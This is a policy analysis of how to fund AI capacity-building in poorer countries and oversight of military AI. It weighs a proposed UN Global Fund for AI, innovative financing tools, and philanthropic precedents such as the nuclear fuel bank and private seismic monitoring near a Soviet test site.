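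| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use in business and public services | The same mix, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | Trains its own large models | Mostly private shares and loans |

The case for a public fund rests on the bottom two tiers. Data-centre investors need steady electricity and customers who can pay, and in these countries the expected return is usually too low for the risk. Private money might come later, once a country has some trained people and working projects. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $258.7 billion of venture capital in 2025, while less than 1% of AI investment goes to social impact. A $3 billion fund would be just over 1% of that venture capital.

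This shows that the market leaves a gap, but a low return can also mean that AI is a poor use of money in a country without reliable power. The United Nations report argues that AI investment will create new markets and strengthen public services. It does not compare that investment with spending the same money on electricity or schools.

Other funds may not fill the gap. For example, a summit on AI in Africa resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund. Even if that fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements. Several of those announcements also included no information about where the money would come from.

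The Global Fund for AI would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. Each would get a minimum of skills, computing, data and reusable models, along with a national strategy. If the 92 countries the UN counts as vulnerable shared the money equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. That could pay for a small national AI centre and some training, but probably not for repairs to a power grid.

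A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and recipients' representatives would run the fund, and independent technical panels would assess the projects. Small donors and civil-society organisations would sit on an advisory group, which is supposed to keep commercial interests from dominating. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions but report its spending only in total, so outsiders might know who got a grant but not what it paid for. The fund would close once it had met its goals. That may be too soon, since some of the necessary institutions take a decade to build, according to the white paper behind the Khaleej Times article.

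### Has anyone pledged money?

In September 2025, Guterres promised to begin consultations on the fund soon (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). Five months later, he set a target of $3 billion, the top of the original range (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of companies as large as Amazon and Alphabet.

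The target does not seem to have produced any public pledges, and the General Assembly does not seem to have decided to create the fund. The United Nations' tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, marks only the submission of the 2025 report as completed. In May 2026, two groups that work on digital rights, CCG and GNI (2026), were still urging governments to proceed with the fund.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was an obvious place to do that. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in their written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. The South Centre (2026), a think tank set up by developing countries, told the meeting that the Dialogue's commitments needed financing. The co-chairs' conclusions, as set out in the UN Innovation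 Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe sustained investment as "essential" but do not mention a fund.

Governments and universities set up a network for AI capacity-building in Geneva the day before the Dialogue, according to Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. A network can share courses and experts without a large budget, which may have made it easier to agree on. The next Dialogue is on 3–4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). By then the UN will have a new secretary-general, who may have other priorities.

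The United States is an unlikely donor. Michael Kratsios of the White House repeated the US objection to international control of AI at the Security Council in September 2026, saying that talks must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A fund that only pays for training would govern very little, but the United States may still object to it because it would be a UN fund and would help countries take part in UN talks.

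Companies might be more willing, since the fund would create customers for them. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, sees this as the problem. If large technology companies supply the infrastructure and expertise, poor countries may depend on them even more. Free computing credits, which the UN also wants companies to offer, could increase this dependence if switching suppliers later is expensive.

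### Donations on transactions

One of the UN's ideas is that a group of large technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". The calculation is simple:

transactions needed = money wanted ÷ share donated

| Share donated | To raise $1 billion | To raise $3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $30 trillion |
| 0.05% | $2 trillion | $6 trillion |

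Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had revenue of roughly $2 trillion in 2025. Donating 0.05% of that would raise $1 billion a year, while 0.01% would raise $200 million. The UN does not define which transactions are relevant, and that definition matters more than the rate. Visa alone handles more than $10 trillion of payments a year, so including card payments would raise more than $1 billion even at 0.01%.

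The companies could afford this, but each would have reason to let the others pay. A company that left the group would save perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year and still benefit from any new markets. The UN makes a similar suggestion for cryptocurrency exchanges, whose income from trading fees rises and falls with the market.

### Borrowing against pledges

With AI development bonds, governments would promise yearly payments, and a finance body would borrow against these promises so that the fund could spend the money early. Suppose donors promise $90 million a year for 15 years, starting in a year's time, and investors accept 4% interest. The bonds would raise:

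$90 million × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.04 = $90 million × 11.118 ≈ $1.0 billion

The donors would pay $1.35 billion in total, so getting the money early would cost about $350 million in interest. Without the bonds, the fund would have received only $450 million after five years. A real scheme would probably borrow somewhat less than $1 billion, in case a donor failed to pay.

Whether the interest is worth paying depends on what the fund buys. The United Nations report describes bonds as particularly suitable for data centres, which need a lot of money upfront. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, and donors would still be paying for them a decade later. Bonds make more sense for buildings and power connections, or for training a first group of teachers who can train others.

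### Debt relief, loans and payment by results

Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if its government spent an equivalent sum on AI. A government that no longer had to repay $100 million but had to spend $100 million on AI would have no more money for anything else, although the UN says the arrangement would give the country immediate fiscal relief. The government would gain some flexibility if it could spend the money at home in its own currency instead of finding dollars.

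The country is better off if the required spending is smaller, say $60 million. But the creditor then gives up $100 million to produce $60 million of AI spending, so a direct grant would have been cheaper. If the country could have repaid only $50 million, the creditor loses less, but the country must spend $10 million more than it would have repaid. Debt swaps therefore work best when a creditor is willing to write off debt but would not give the same amount in cash.

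Co-financing would combine the fund's grants with loans from development banks. If the banks lent $2 for every $1 the fund gave, $1 billion in grants would support $3 billion of projects, but recipients would have to repay the $2 billion in loans. The grant is the useful part for tier 0 countries, which may earn nothing from a computing centre for years.

The last method is payment by results, in which the fund releases money as a country reaches agreed milestones. But the easiest milestones to check may mean little. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, and a consultant could write one for each of them without changing what any ministry does. The UN's own report illustrates the problem when it says that more than 87% of the graduates of a German training course "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". One official cannot implement a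 national strategy, so the figure probably counts something less than that.

The UN's scientific panel on AI similarly found in November 2026 that computing power, models and training numbers only partly measure capacity, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A better milestone might be whether officials can test an AI system in a local language and reject it if it fails.

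### What the health funds show

Most of these ideas come from global health, where they have raised large sums. Unitaid, an agency that helps poor countries get medicines and tests, has received more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. That is about $130 million a year, and at that rate an AI fund would need more than seven years to raise $1 billion. Governments require airlines to collect the ticket charge from passengers, but the UN wants AI companies to donate voluntarily, which would probably raise less than a similar tax.

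The AI bonds would follow the example of Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Donor governments made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank turned them into bonds. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Borrowing made sense because children who have to wait for a vaccine may die, and those vaccinated early are protected for years. The case for borrowing is weaker for AI, because a country loses much less by getting its AI strategy two years late.

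The largest precedent is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Countries design their own programmes, independent experts review them, and further payments depend on results. *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026) credits the partnership with helping to save 72 million lives. That figure is the fund's own and depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the programmes, but the fund clearly paid for treatment on a huge scale.

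Even this fund is now short of money. It sought $18 billion for its latest three-year round and had raised $11.4 billion by November 2025. Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025) reported that the American pledge had fallen from $6 billion to $4.6 billion. The European Commission later lowered its contribution too, to €700 million, a pledge Euronews (2026) reported in April. Only €185 million of that was immediately available. The gap was still $5.36 billion in October, according to Sassmannshausen's *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (2026).

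Pledges can also go unpaid. Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment* found that the United States had paid only $3.12 billion of the $6 billion it promised for 2023–25. An AI fund that announced $3 billion in pledges might have much less to spend.

Private donors could help, but they are unlikely to replace governments. They promised about 12% of the $11.3 billion pledged to the Global Fund in November, according to figures in i-Base's *Global Fund announces $11.3 billion in pledges for 8th round of funding*. The Gates Foundation pledged $912 million (Global Fund, 2025), more than two-thirds of the private total. With the same split, governments would have to provide about $2.6 billion of a $3 billion AI fund.

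The AI fund would ask the same finance ministries for money while the health fund is still billions short. The AI fund has a weaker case, because donors to the health fund can count the mosquito nets delivered and patients treated, and few voters will feel the same urgency about computing clusters. The AI fund might have more success with technology companies, but so far they have shown no public sign that they would pay.

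### What states need for military AI

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised five regional consultations on military AI in 2025, ahead of the A Coruña summit. Afina, of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. Participants said that states differ widely in expertise, data and institutions, and that they now need practical tools more than further principles. Some governments reported progress on procurement and legal review. The summit's *Pathways to Action* backed testing and regional centres.

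A legal review checks whether an army may lawfully use a new weapon. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must carry out these reviews, but few governments are known to have a standing procedure. AI makes the reviews harder because lawyers need engineers to explain how the system behaves, and a software update may change the result.

Most states will buy military AI from abroad. Arguello, who heads NPSGlobal, a non-profit foundation in Argentina, argues in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* that the urgent task for these states is to do so without becoming dependent on the supplier. The brief, which builds on remarks at the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, recommends checking suppliers before purchase, keeping systems open to audit, planning how to communicate about incidents, and retiring old systems securely. These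 are one expert's proposals, but they fit what the consultations found, and a small team could teach most of them.

Nobody seems to have published a budget for this. The figures below are assumptions, meant to show the rough scale:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regional centres | 5 centres with 8 staff each, at $150,000 per employee | $6.0 million |
| Courses | 400 officials, at $8,000 each | $3.2 million |
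| Advice on particular purchases | 20 visits by experts, at $50,000 each | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$10.2 million** |

This is close to the low estimate for an inspectorate, $11 million a year. Four officials from each of 100 countries could attend a course every year. The estimate leaves out test ranges and equipment, which could cost much more.

### Could the civilian fund or aid budgets pay?

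The Global Fund for AI could easily afford $10 million a year, but its mandate is AI for sustainable development. The UN report discusses health, farming, education and similar fields, and proposes no help for armed forces. Its tiers would also be a poor guide to military needs, because a country without an AI strategy or a data centre can still import drones that use AI.

Some of the civilian money would help indirectly. An engineer who learns to test a medical AI system could later advise a defence ministry, and the fund wants every country to be able to take part in international talks on AI. But an army could use the new computing centre, so the fund, like the World Bank, would need to insist on civilian use.

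Aid agencies face a similar limit. The main donor countries follow rules on what counts as official development assistance, set by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The rules exclude military equipment and most services to armed forces. Training for soldiers counts only in limited cases, such as courses on human rights or humanitarian law, and must have civilian oversight and a clear development purpose. Governments may pay for other military help, but they can't count it towards their aid targets.

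The OECD does not seem to have ruled on military AI, so the table is an interpretation of the general rules.

| Type of help | Civilian AI fund | Official aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General AI training for civil servants | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching auditors and members of parliament to scrutinise defence purchases | Possibly | Probably |
| Teaching military lawyers humanitarian law | Unlikely | Sometimes |
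| Reviewing a particular weapon before an army buys it | No | Probably not |
| Equipment for testing weapons | No | No |

Foreign and defence ministries would therefore have to pay for much of the work specific to weapons. Some already do on a small scale. South Korea and Spain funded Afina's study, and seven European governments and Microsoft support the UNIDIR programme that produced it.

### Trust funds for arms-control help

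Governments could pay for capacity-building through a kind of fund that already exists. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, has had a voluntary trust fund since 2016. It helps countries write export laws, train customs officers and keep records of arms transfers. The fund has received somewhat more than $10 million, mostly from European countries and a few other rich ones, and has paid for dozens of projects. Grants are normally limited to $100,000 per project.

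A $100,000 grant would cover a government's work to draft a procurement checklist for military AI and train the officials who use it. But donors have given the arms-trade fund an average of just over $1 million a year. The AI programme above would need several times that amount, or would have to start with one or two regional centres.

The results of the arms-trade fund are hard to judge. It can show that countries held workshops or drafted laws, but a change in how they sell weapons would be stronger evidence. Over the treaty's first decade, the share of members that filed their required annual reports fell, even though help with reporting was available. Part of the fall may be due to new members with small administrations, which training can help. Some governments may also not want to publish their arms sales, and training does not address that.

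UNODA runs a second fund, UNSCAR, which supports work on the arms trade and small arms. It funds UN agencies, regional organisations and non-profit groups, whereas the treaty's own fund supports governments directly. Funding organisations can be quicker, because an experienced one can run the same course in several countries, but the expertise may leave with the trainers. The CCW also has a sponsorship programme that pays for delegates from poorer countries to attend its meetings. For military AI, donors could begin with an earmarked contribution to one of UNODA's existing trust funds, which would avoid years of negotiation over a new one.

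Far more money is available for making armies stronger. The European Peace Facility, which EU countries finance outside the normal EU budget, has a ceiling of about €17 billion for 2021 to 2027. Much of it has gone to arms for Ukraine, but it has also paid for equipment and training in Africa and elsewhere. If the EU helps an army buy equipment that uses AI, it could spend a small part of the grant on legal review and testing. Setting aside 1% of a €50 million package, for example, would provide €500,000.

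### Does training spread military AI?

The main objection to capacity-building is that teaching armies to handle AI may also encourage them to buy it. Officials who have attended a course may feel more confident about a purchase, and they can come to treat a legal review as an endorsement. Skills and software can also pass to armed groups, a concern that participants raised throughout the consultations in Afina's study. Nuclear aid is a possible precedent. The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the IAEA had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle. The aid did not necessarily cause the weapons programmes, because countries that already wanted a weapon may have been keener to ask for help.

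The best reply is that armies are buying AI anyway, and sellers have little reason to teach them when to refuse. A buyer who knows what to ask may reject a system that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, or insist on being able to switch it off. This argument is strong for training lawyers, auditors and procurement officers. It is weaker for training test engineers, because finding a fault in a targeting system is also the first step towards making it more accurate. A more accurate weapon may spare civilians, but a government may also be tempted to use it more often.

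Donors can limit the risk by paying for advice and courses but refusing to supply models, computing power or weapons data. They could also publish the course material so that neighbouring countries can see what an army is learning. They could reasonably refuse to train armies that attack civilians, although those armies may need legal advice most. In those countries, donors could still train judges and journalists, who may be better placed than the army's own lawyers to object to a purchase.

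## Should civil-society organisations be funders?

Foundations could usefully pay for the early stages of military AI oversight, such as testing inspection tools, and for independent groups that check what governments say. They should not pay the inspectors. Private donors have some experience of such early work, having paid in 1986 for American scientists to set up instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site while the two governments were still arguing about how to verify a test ban. But most civil-society organisations have no money to give, and those that do could cover only part of an inspectorate's budget.

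### Who has money to give?

| Type | Example | Where its money comes from | What it could pay for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign group | Stop Killer Robots | Grants and donations | Its own monitoring and campaigns |
| Research institute | Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), Canada | Governments, foundations, a wealthy founder | Its own studies |
| Grant-making foundation | Gates Foundation | An endowment or rich living donors | Other people's work, including that of international organisations |
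| Corporate donor (not civil society) | Microsoft | Its business | Much the same, but with a commercial interest |

Foundations often pay for the work of the other two civil-society groups. Open Philanthropy's grant record *Centre for International Governance Innovation* lists $300,000 for a CIGI project on international cooperation over AI risks. If a campaign group had to help pay for inspections, its donors would be paying indirectly. A few non-profits do raise large sums from rich supporters for a single project, and they produced the two arms-control precedents below.

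American foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, according to Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. Roughly a third of it, or about $17 million a year, went to governance and policy. They call this a floor because their database has gaps, and giving has probably grown since. But even $50 million a year would pay for only a third of the high estimate for an inspectorate ($149 million), with nothing left for other work on AI governance.

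Whether foundations should fund an AI inspectorate depends partly on what their money would pay for. If the inspectorate copied the IAEA's rule against using donations for inspectors' salaries, foundations could still pay to develop its tools. This would cost about $1 million a year in the low estimate and $16 million in the high one, or about a tenth of the budget in each case. Start-up costs are also suitable for foundations to fund because they are temporary.

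Independent monitoring is another good use of private money, since it needs no place in the inspectorate's budget. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has no inspectorate, but since 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a civil-society coalition, has published regular reports on countries' compliance. Governments provide much of the money for these reports. A similar group could collect reports of accidents involving military AI. It would miss whatever armed forces kept secret, but it could start without a treaty.

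### Paying for an interim institution

Harris and Deb make the fullest case for private money. They want one or more philanthropists to give tens of millions of dollars for the first three years of an Interim International AI Institution. Its 50 to 60 experts would work in one place, helping governments write compatible AI laws, coordinating technical standards and supporting research in the public interest. The United Nations could take it over after three years, or sooner.

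The argument for civil-society funding is mainly about speed. Governments can take years to agree on a new body, while a foundation can approve a grant in weeks. A foundation can also accept that a project may fail, whereas a minister has to defend the loss in parliament. It doesn't need any government's vote either, which is an advantage when one country can block a decision, as in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons.

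The price would plausibly cover the staff. At the $200,000 to $300,000 per employee assumed earlier for an inspectorate, 50 to 60 experts would cost $30 million to $54 million over three years. But Harris and Deb also suggest that the institution could build a global version of the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme to give researchers computing power. Curl puts the American scheme's estimated budget at $2.6 billion over six years, so tens of millions would pay for little more than planning a global version.

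Nobody seems to have founded the institution, but part of the gap has closed since 2024, because the UN now has its scientific panel and its yearly Dialogue on civilian AI. Private money helped with the preparation. Omidyar Network's *Biden administration made two announcements on AI* describes philanthropic support for the UN's advisory body on AI before money from member states was available. That body went on to recommend the panel, the Dialogue and a global fund, which still has no public pledges.

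Omidyar Network is a philanthropic organisation, and Deb was a managing director there, so the case for philanthropy comes partly from people who practise it. The example is still a good one, because a small, early gift paid for experts to write proposals and governments then decided which to adopt.

The institution Harris and Deb propose would advise governments that want help. It would not inspect armed forces, which do not have to let an adviser in. A military version could draft inspection procedures or a model treaty and test them on civilian computers, but it would need a government's permission to go further.

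### The nuclear fuel bank

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, offered the IAEA $50 million to start a reserve of low-enriched uranium for nuclear reactors. A country whose supplier cut it off could turn to the reserve, so countries would have less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also produce material for bombs. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett.

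NTI attached two conditions. The IAEA had to receive another $100 million, or uranium of the same value, and it had to take the steps needed to approve the reserve. The donors' contributions, as NTI listed them when Kuwait joined, were:

| Donor | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| NTI, with Buffett's money | $50 million |
| United States | $50 million |
| European Union | $32 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
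| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$157 million** |

Each private dollar came with a little over two dollars from governments. Some governments might have paid anyway, but the condition gave them a target and a reason to pay sooner. NTI's *A “Breakthrough” in Global Cooperation to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* quotes its co-chairman Sam Nunn, the former senator behind the programme to secure Soviet weapons, as saying that an organisation with flexible money can sometimes be a catalyst for governments.

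Governments took until 2009 to provide the matching money, and the IAEA's board approved the reserve in December 2010 (The Moscow Times, *UN to Start Uranium Bank*, 2010). The uranium reached the reserve's host country, Kazakhstan, in 2019, thirteen years after the offer. Private money was available quickly, but it could not speed up governments' choice of a site or their contract negotiations.

The bank now holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. According to the IAEA, the donors pledged enough to cover the estimated costs until 2036, and none of the money comes from the agency's regular budget. The plant's operator told reporters that no country had asked for any of the fuel (The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). The bank exists for emergencies, so the lack of requests doesn't mean it has failed, but it does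 make the benefit hard to measure. Nobody can easily tell whether a country decided against enrichment because the bank was there.

An offer with matching conditions could work for military AI, but it would meet more resistance than the fuel bank, which offers countries something they may want and leaves them free to ignore it. Inspectors ask to enter places that armed forces want to keep closed, and $50 million is unlikely to persuade a great power to open them.

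NTI also helped launch the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund with a gift in 2001, and that work still depends mostly on donors. A donor could improve on NTI's conditions by insisting that states pay permanent dues. For example, a foundation might offer $20 million for inspection tools on condition that a group of states first agreed to pay the inspectors from assessed contributions.

### Private scientists near a Soviet test site

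The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing in August 1985 and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused and argued that nobody could verify a halt. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. Seismometers can detect underground explosions, so the stations would show whether verification was possible.

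The Soviet side wanted the Americans to arrive within about a month. The physicist Thomas Cochran, who led the project for NRDC, later recalled raising half a million dollars from each of three foundations at a meeting of funders in New York (Cochran, 2026, *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*). In a talk at the time, he put the amount raised in the first three weeks at about $1 million (Cochran, 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). More than 100 individuals also gave money, and the Soviet side paid part of the total cost (Los Angeles Times, 1986, *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification*).

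NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the project's first-year costs at $2.4 million, or very roughly $7 million in today's prices. The first station opened on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement.

The access came with limits. When the team reached Moscow with 20 tons of equipment, officials said it had no permission to travel to the area. Cochran then signed a memorandum accepting that the project did not need to record nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military officer flew to each station before every test to have the instruments shut down and sealed. Restarting them took so long that in the first weeks the stations were off about half the time.

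Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm, because the aim was to show that such stations could detect secret tests, and the Soviet government was now telling NRDC when it planned a test. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but an inspectorate could not let the inspected country decide when to switch off the equipment.

The American government also put obstacles in the way. It limited the Soviet scientists' visas to seven days and barred them from the Nevada stations unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. NRDC had offered to hand the project over to the government. The US Air Force took over the seismic programme and its funding in 1988, according to Cochran's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024).

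The project also affected the debate in Congress. In August 1986, after a congressman displayed the first recording from Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests, but it dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, link the stations to the end of American testing in 1992 and the test-ban treaty of 1996. They took part in these events, and the end of the Cold War would explain much of the change even without the seismometers. The demonstration did weaken the argument that verification was impossible.

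A similar project for AI could put the same monitoring equipment in one American and one Chinese civilian data centre and publish how well it worked. Seven million dollars might be enough, since companies are already building some of the equipment. The comparison is imperfect because the AI equipment would have to sit inside the building, whereas a seismometer can detect an explosion from 200 kilometres away. Both governments would also have to approve the exchange, and the United States restricts exports of AI technology to China.

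### Gates money at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) is an example of private money becoming permanent. The Gates Foundation made 640 grants to it between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion. These figures come from researchers at Queen Mary University of London, as reported in CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*.

Almost 60% of the money, $3.2 billion, went to eradicating polio, and less than 1% went to strengthening health systems. The foundation supplied 56.5% of WHO's polio funding in 2022 and 2023, so the programme would have been in serious trouble without it. The researchers argue that diseases such as malaria now do far more damage than polio, and that WHO neglects work that doesn't interest its donors.

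The foundation says in its defence that polio is close to eradication and that it can take risks there that others will not. It also says that governments should be WHO's main funders and that it hopes its own share will shrink. WHO credits the partnership with helping to save millions of lives. Polio is still a low priority by this year's deaths, but it would spread again if the campaign stopped, so comparing deaths alone is a little unfair.

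Governments earmark their money too. Margaret Chan, then head of WHO, said in 2014 that the budget was "driven by what I call donor interests" (Gigafact's *Is the Gates Foundation the largest non-government funder* (2020)). The Gates Foundation is unusual because it is a single private donor that gives so much. It gave WHO over $763 million in 2024–25, more than any other donor, according to Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of corporate influence on the UN.

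An inspectorate is more vulnerable than a health agency to donors who choose what their money funds. If a donor pays only for polio vaccines, children still get vaccinated. But an inspectorate loses its claim to be fair if a donor pays for inspections of drones but not of targeting software, or of one country but not its rival, even when the donor never interferes with the findings.

### Objections and replies

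Critics of private funding say that foundations have no public mandate. The Gates Foundation's trustees are not elected, yet in 2005 Bill Gates became the first speaker from outside government to address WHO's assembly, and de Bengy Puyvallée et al. (2025) describe the foundation's international standing as sometimes akin to that of a sovereign state. Supporters reply that governments can accept the money and still make the decisions, as the IAEA's board did when it voted on the fuel bank. This works fairly well for a single project but less well over decades, because officials learn which proposals a donor is likely to fund and stop writing the others.

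Another worry is that states will let philanthropists pay in their place. In 1997, when the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion, the media owner Ted Turner promised $1 billion. He first planned to pay off the American debt, but the money went to UN causes through a new foundation, and the debt remained. When the General Assembly lowered the American share of the budget in 2000, Turner offered $34 million to cover the gap for the first year. That gift did relieve governments of a bill, but it also helped settle a long dispute.

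Private donors did not stop states from paying more to WHO. Members' dues provided 75% of its income in the early 1970s, and voluntary contributions now provide about 90%. But voluntary contributions had already become the main source in the 1990s, before the Gates Foundation existed, so the foundation cannot have started the decline in the dues' share. Members have since agreed to two 20% increases in their dues, the second in May 2025 (WHO (2025)).

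Private donors also could not replace a great power's funding. The United States paid WHO between $163 million and $816 million a year in the decade before it completed its withdrawal in January 2026, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation offered up to $58 million for 2025 to 2028, or about $15 million a year (Fierce Pharma's *After WHO loses its top donor in US*). China promised much more, an extra $500 million over five years (Swissinfo), but this increases WHO's dependence on another government.

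Foundations can also stop funding a field. The MacArthur Foundation's *Countering the AI Arms Race* cites long-term coordination as one of philanthropy's strengths. Yet MacArthur, which had been one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. It gave grantees time to adjust, which some governments do not do. An inspectorate could protect itself by asking for the whole gift at the start. A small AI inspectorate would need an endowment of about $275 million, less than a third of Turner's $1 billion.

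The source of the money is a harder problem for AI than it was for uranium. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI. A donor with shares in a company that supplies armed forces could gain if inspectors were lenient with that company or harsh with its competitors. A government that dislikes a report will point to those shares even if the foundation and its donors keep their investments separate from their grants, which is the usual defence. Paying in advance reduces a donor's leverage but doesn't remove the suspicion, so an inspectorate would do better to refuse these donors' money for anything close to inspections.

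Campaign groups and research institutes that help to pay for an inspectorate will also find it awkward to call it weak. Foundations can partly avoid this problem by funding critics and tool-builders separately, under different staff, but a campaigner may still hesitate to attack a project funded by its own biggest donor. A research institute or campaign group that wants to judge the inspectorate should have no part in the inspectorate's budget and should publish a list of its own donors.

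Finally, armed forces might refuse to admit people on a private payroll. The Soviet record suggests this depends on what the government wants. In 1989, over the objections of a leading Soviet weapons designer, the navy let Cochran's team measure radiation from a real nuclear warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea. A private visit may have been easier to approve than an official one, because it set no precedent Moscow had to honour. But these were occasional visits for demonstrations that Gorbachev's government found useful. For regular inspections, a country will want to know who is responsible if a secret leaks, and a treaty organisation with its own staff can answer that much better than a charity.

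### Rules for accepting gifts

Daugirdas's rules on the number of donors, each donor's share of the funding and the restrictions donors may set would reduce several of these risks. In Curl's example, a donor could restrict its money to vaccines, but not to COVID-19 vaccines made in its own country. Similarly, a donor to military AI oversight could restrict its money to tools for inspecting data centres, but not to tools for inspecting only Chinese data centres.

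Daugirdas's cap could be set at any level. At 25%, the earlier cases would have fared like this:

| Programme | Largest donor's share | Within a 25% cap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel bank | NTI and the United States, 32% each | No |
| WHO's polio work, 2022–23 | Gates Foundation, 56.5% | No |
| Seismic project, NRDC's first-year costs | Three foundations, about 21% each by Cochran's later account | Yes |

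A 25% cap on each donor's share would have left the fuel bank short of money. Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway gave $25 million between them. If NTI, the United States and the European Union could each have provided only a quarter of the total, that $25 million would have been the last quarter, and the fund would have stopped at $100 million, well short of the $150 million that NTI's conditions required. A new project often has one enthusiastic donor and few others, so a strict cap could stop it from starting. An AI fund could let one donor provide half the money for the first two years and then lower the limit to 25%.

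The cap also needs a rule about connected donors. The vaccine alliance Gavi was WHO's second-largest voluntary contributor in 2024–25, giving $645 million. The Gates Foundation helped to launch Gavi and had given it $4 billion by 2020. Gavi has many other donors, so not all its money should be counted as Gates money, but Gavi and the foundation together provided nearly a quarter of WHO's voluntary contributions. An inspectorate should ask where an intermediary gets its funds before counting it as a separate donor.

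WHO adopted rules on non-state actors in 2016. They cover non-governmental organisations, companies, foundations and universities, and require WHO to check for conflicts of interest before working with any of these groups. WHO also keeps a public register of these partners and publishes each contributor's voluntary contributions every year. The rules did not prevent WHO from depending on one foundation, because they mainly concern whether a donor is suitable. Daugirdas's cap limits how much a suitable donor may give, so an inspectorate would need both the cap and rules like WHO's.

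WHO's rule against any engagement with the arms industry would be especially hard to apply to military AI. An inspectorate could hardly avoid talking to arms manufacturers, but it could refuse their money. It would have to decide whether a company that sells cloud computing to armed forces counts as an arms manufacturer. Excluding every such company would rule out most of the large technology firms. That seems right for funding inspections, but a disclosed and limited gift may be acceptable for public research.

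Strict checks can also exclude small organisations. Gastón Wright argues that the compliance rules of large public funders, though legitimate, keep many organisations from applying for digital policy funding. If an AI fund asked a small monitoring group in Kenya for the same paperwork as a large Western institute, the institute would usually win. Shorter forms for small grants would help, provided every applicant still had to name its donors.

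### Microsoft's roundtable and the company evaluators

Microsoft's support for UNIDIR tests these rules. With the company's support, UNIDIR launched its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which first met in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024 and chose six priorities: capacity-building, trust-building, the human element, data practices, management of AI systems over their life cycle, and the risk of destabilisation. A year later, UNIDIR organised a global conference in Geneva mainly around the same six themes (Afina and Mannsperger, *Benchmark I*).

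Microsoft therefore helped to pay for a meeting whose list shaped a much larger conference. The list's six headings include neither verification nor a ban on any weapon, and a company that sells to armed forces might prefer to leave both out. But the eleven priorities that states named in 2025 did not include verification either, so the omission is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence. The conference also heard the concern, uncomfortable for Microsoft, that a defence ministry loses some control when private technology companies own most of its critical infrastructure. Afina and Mannsperger report this concern in the Dutch case study.

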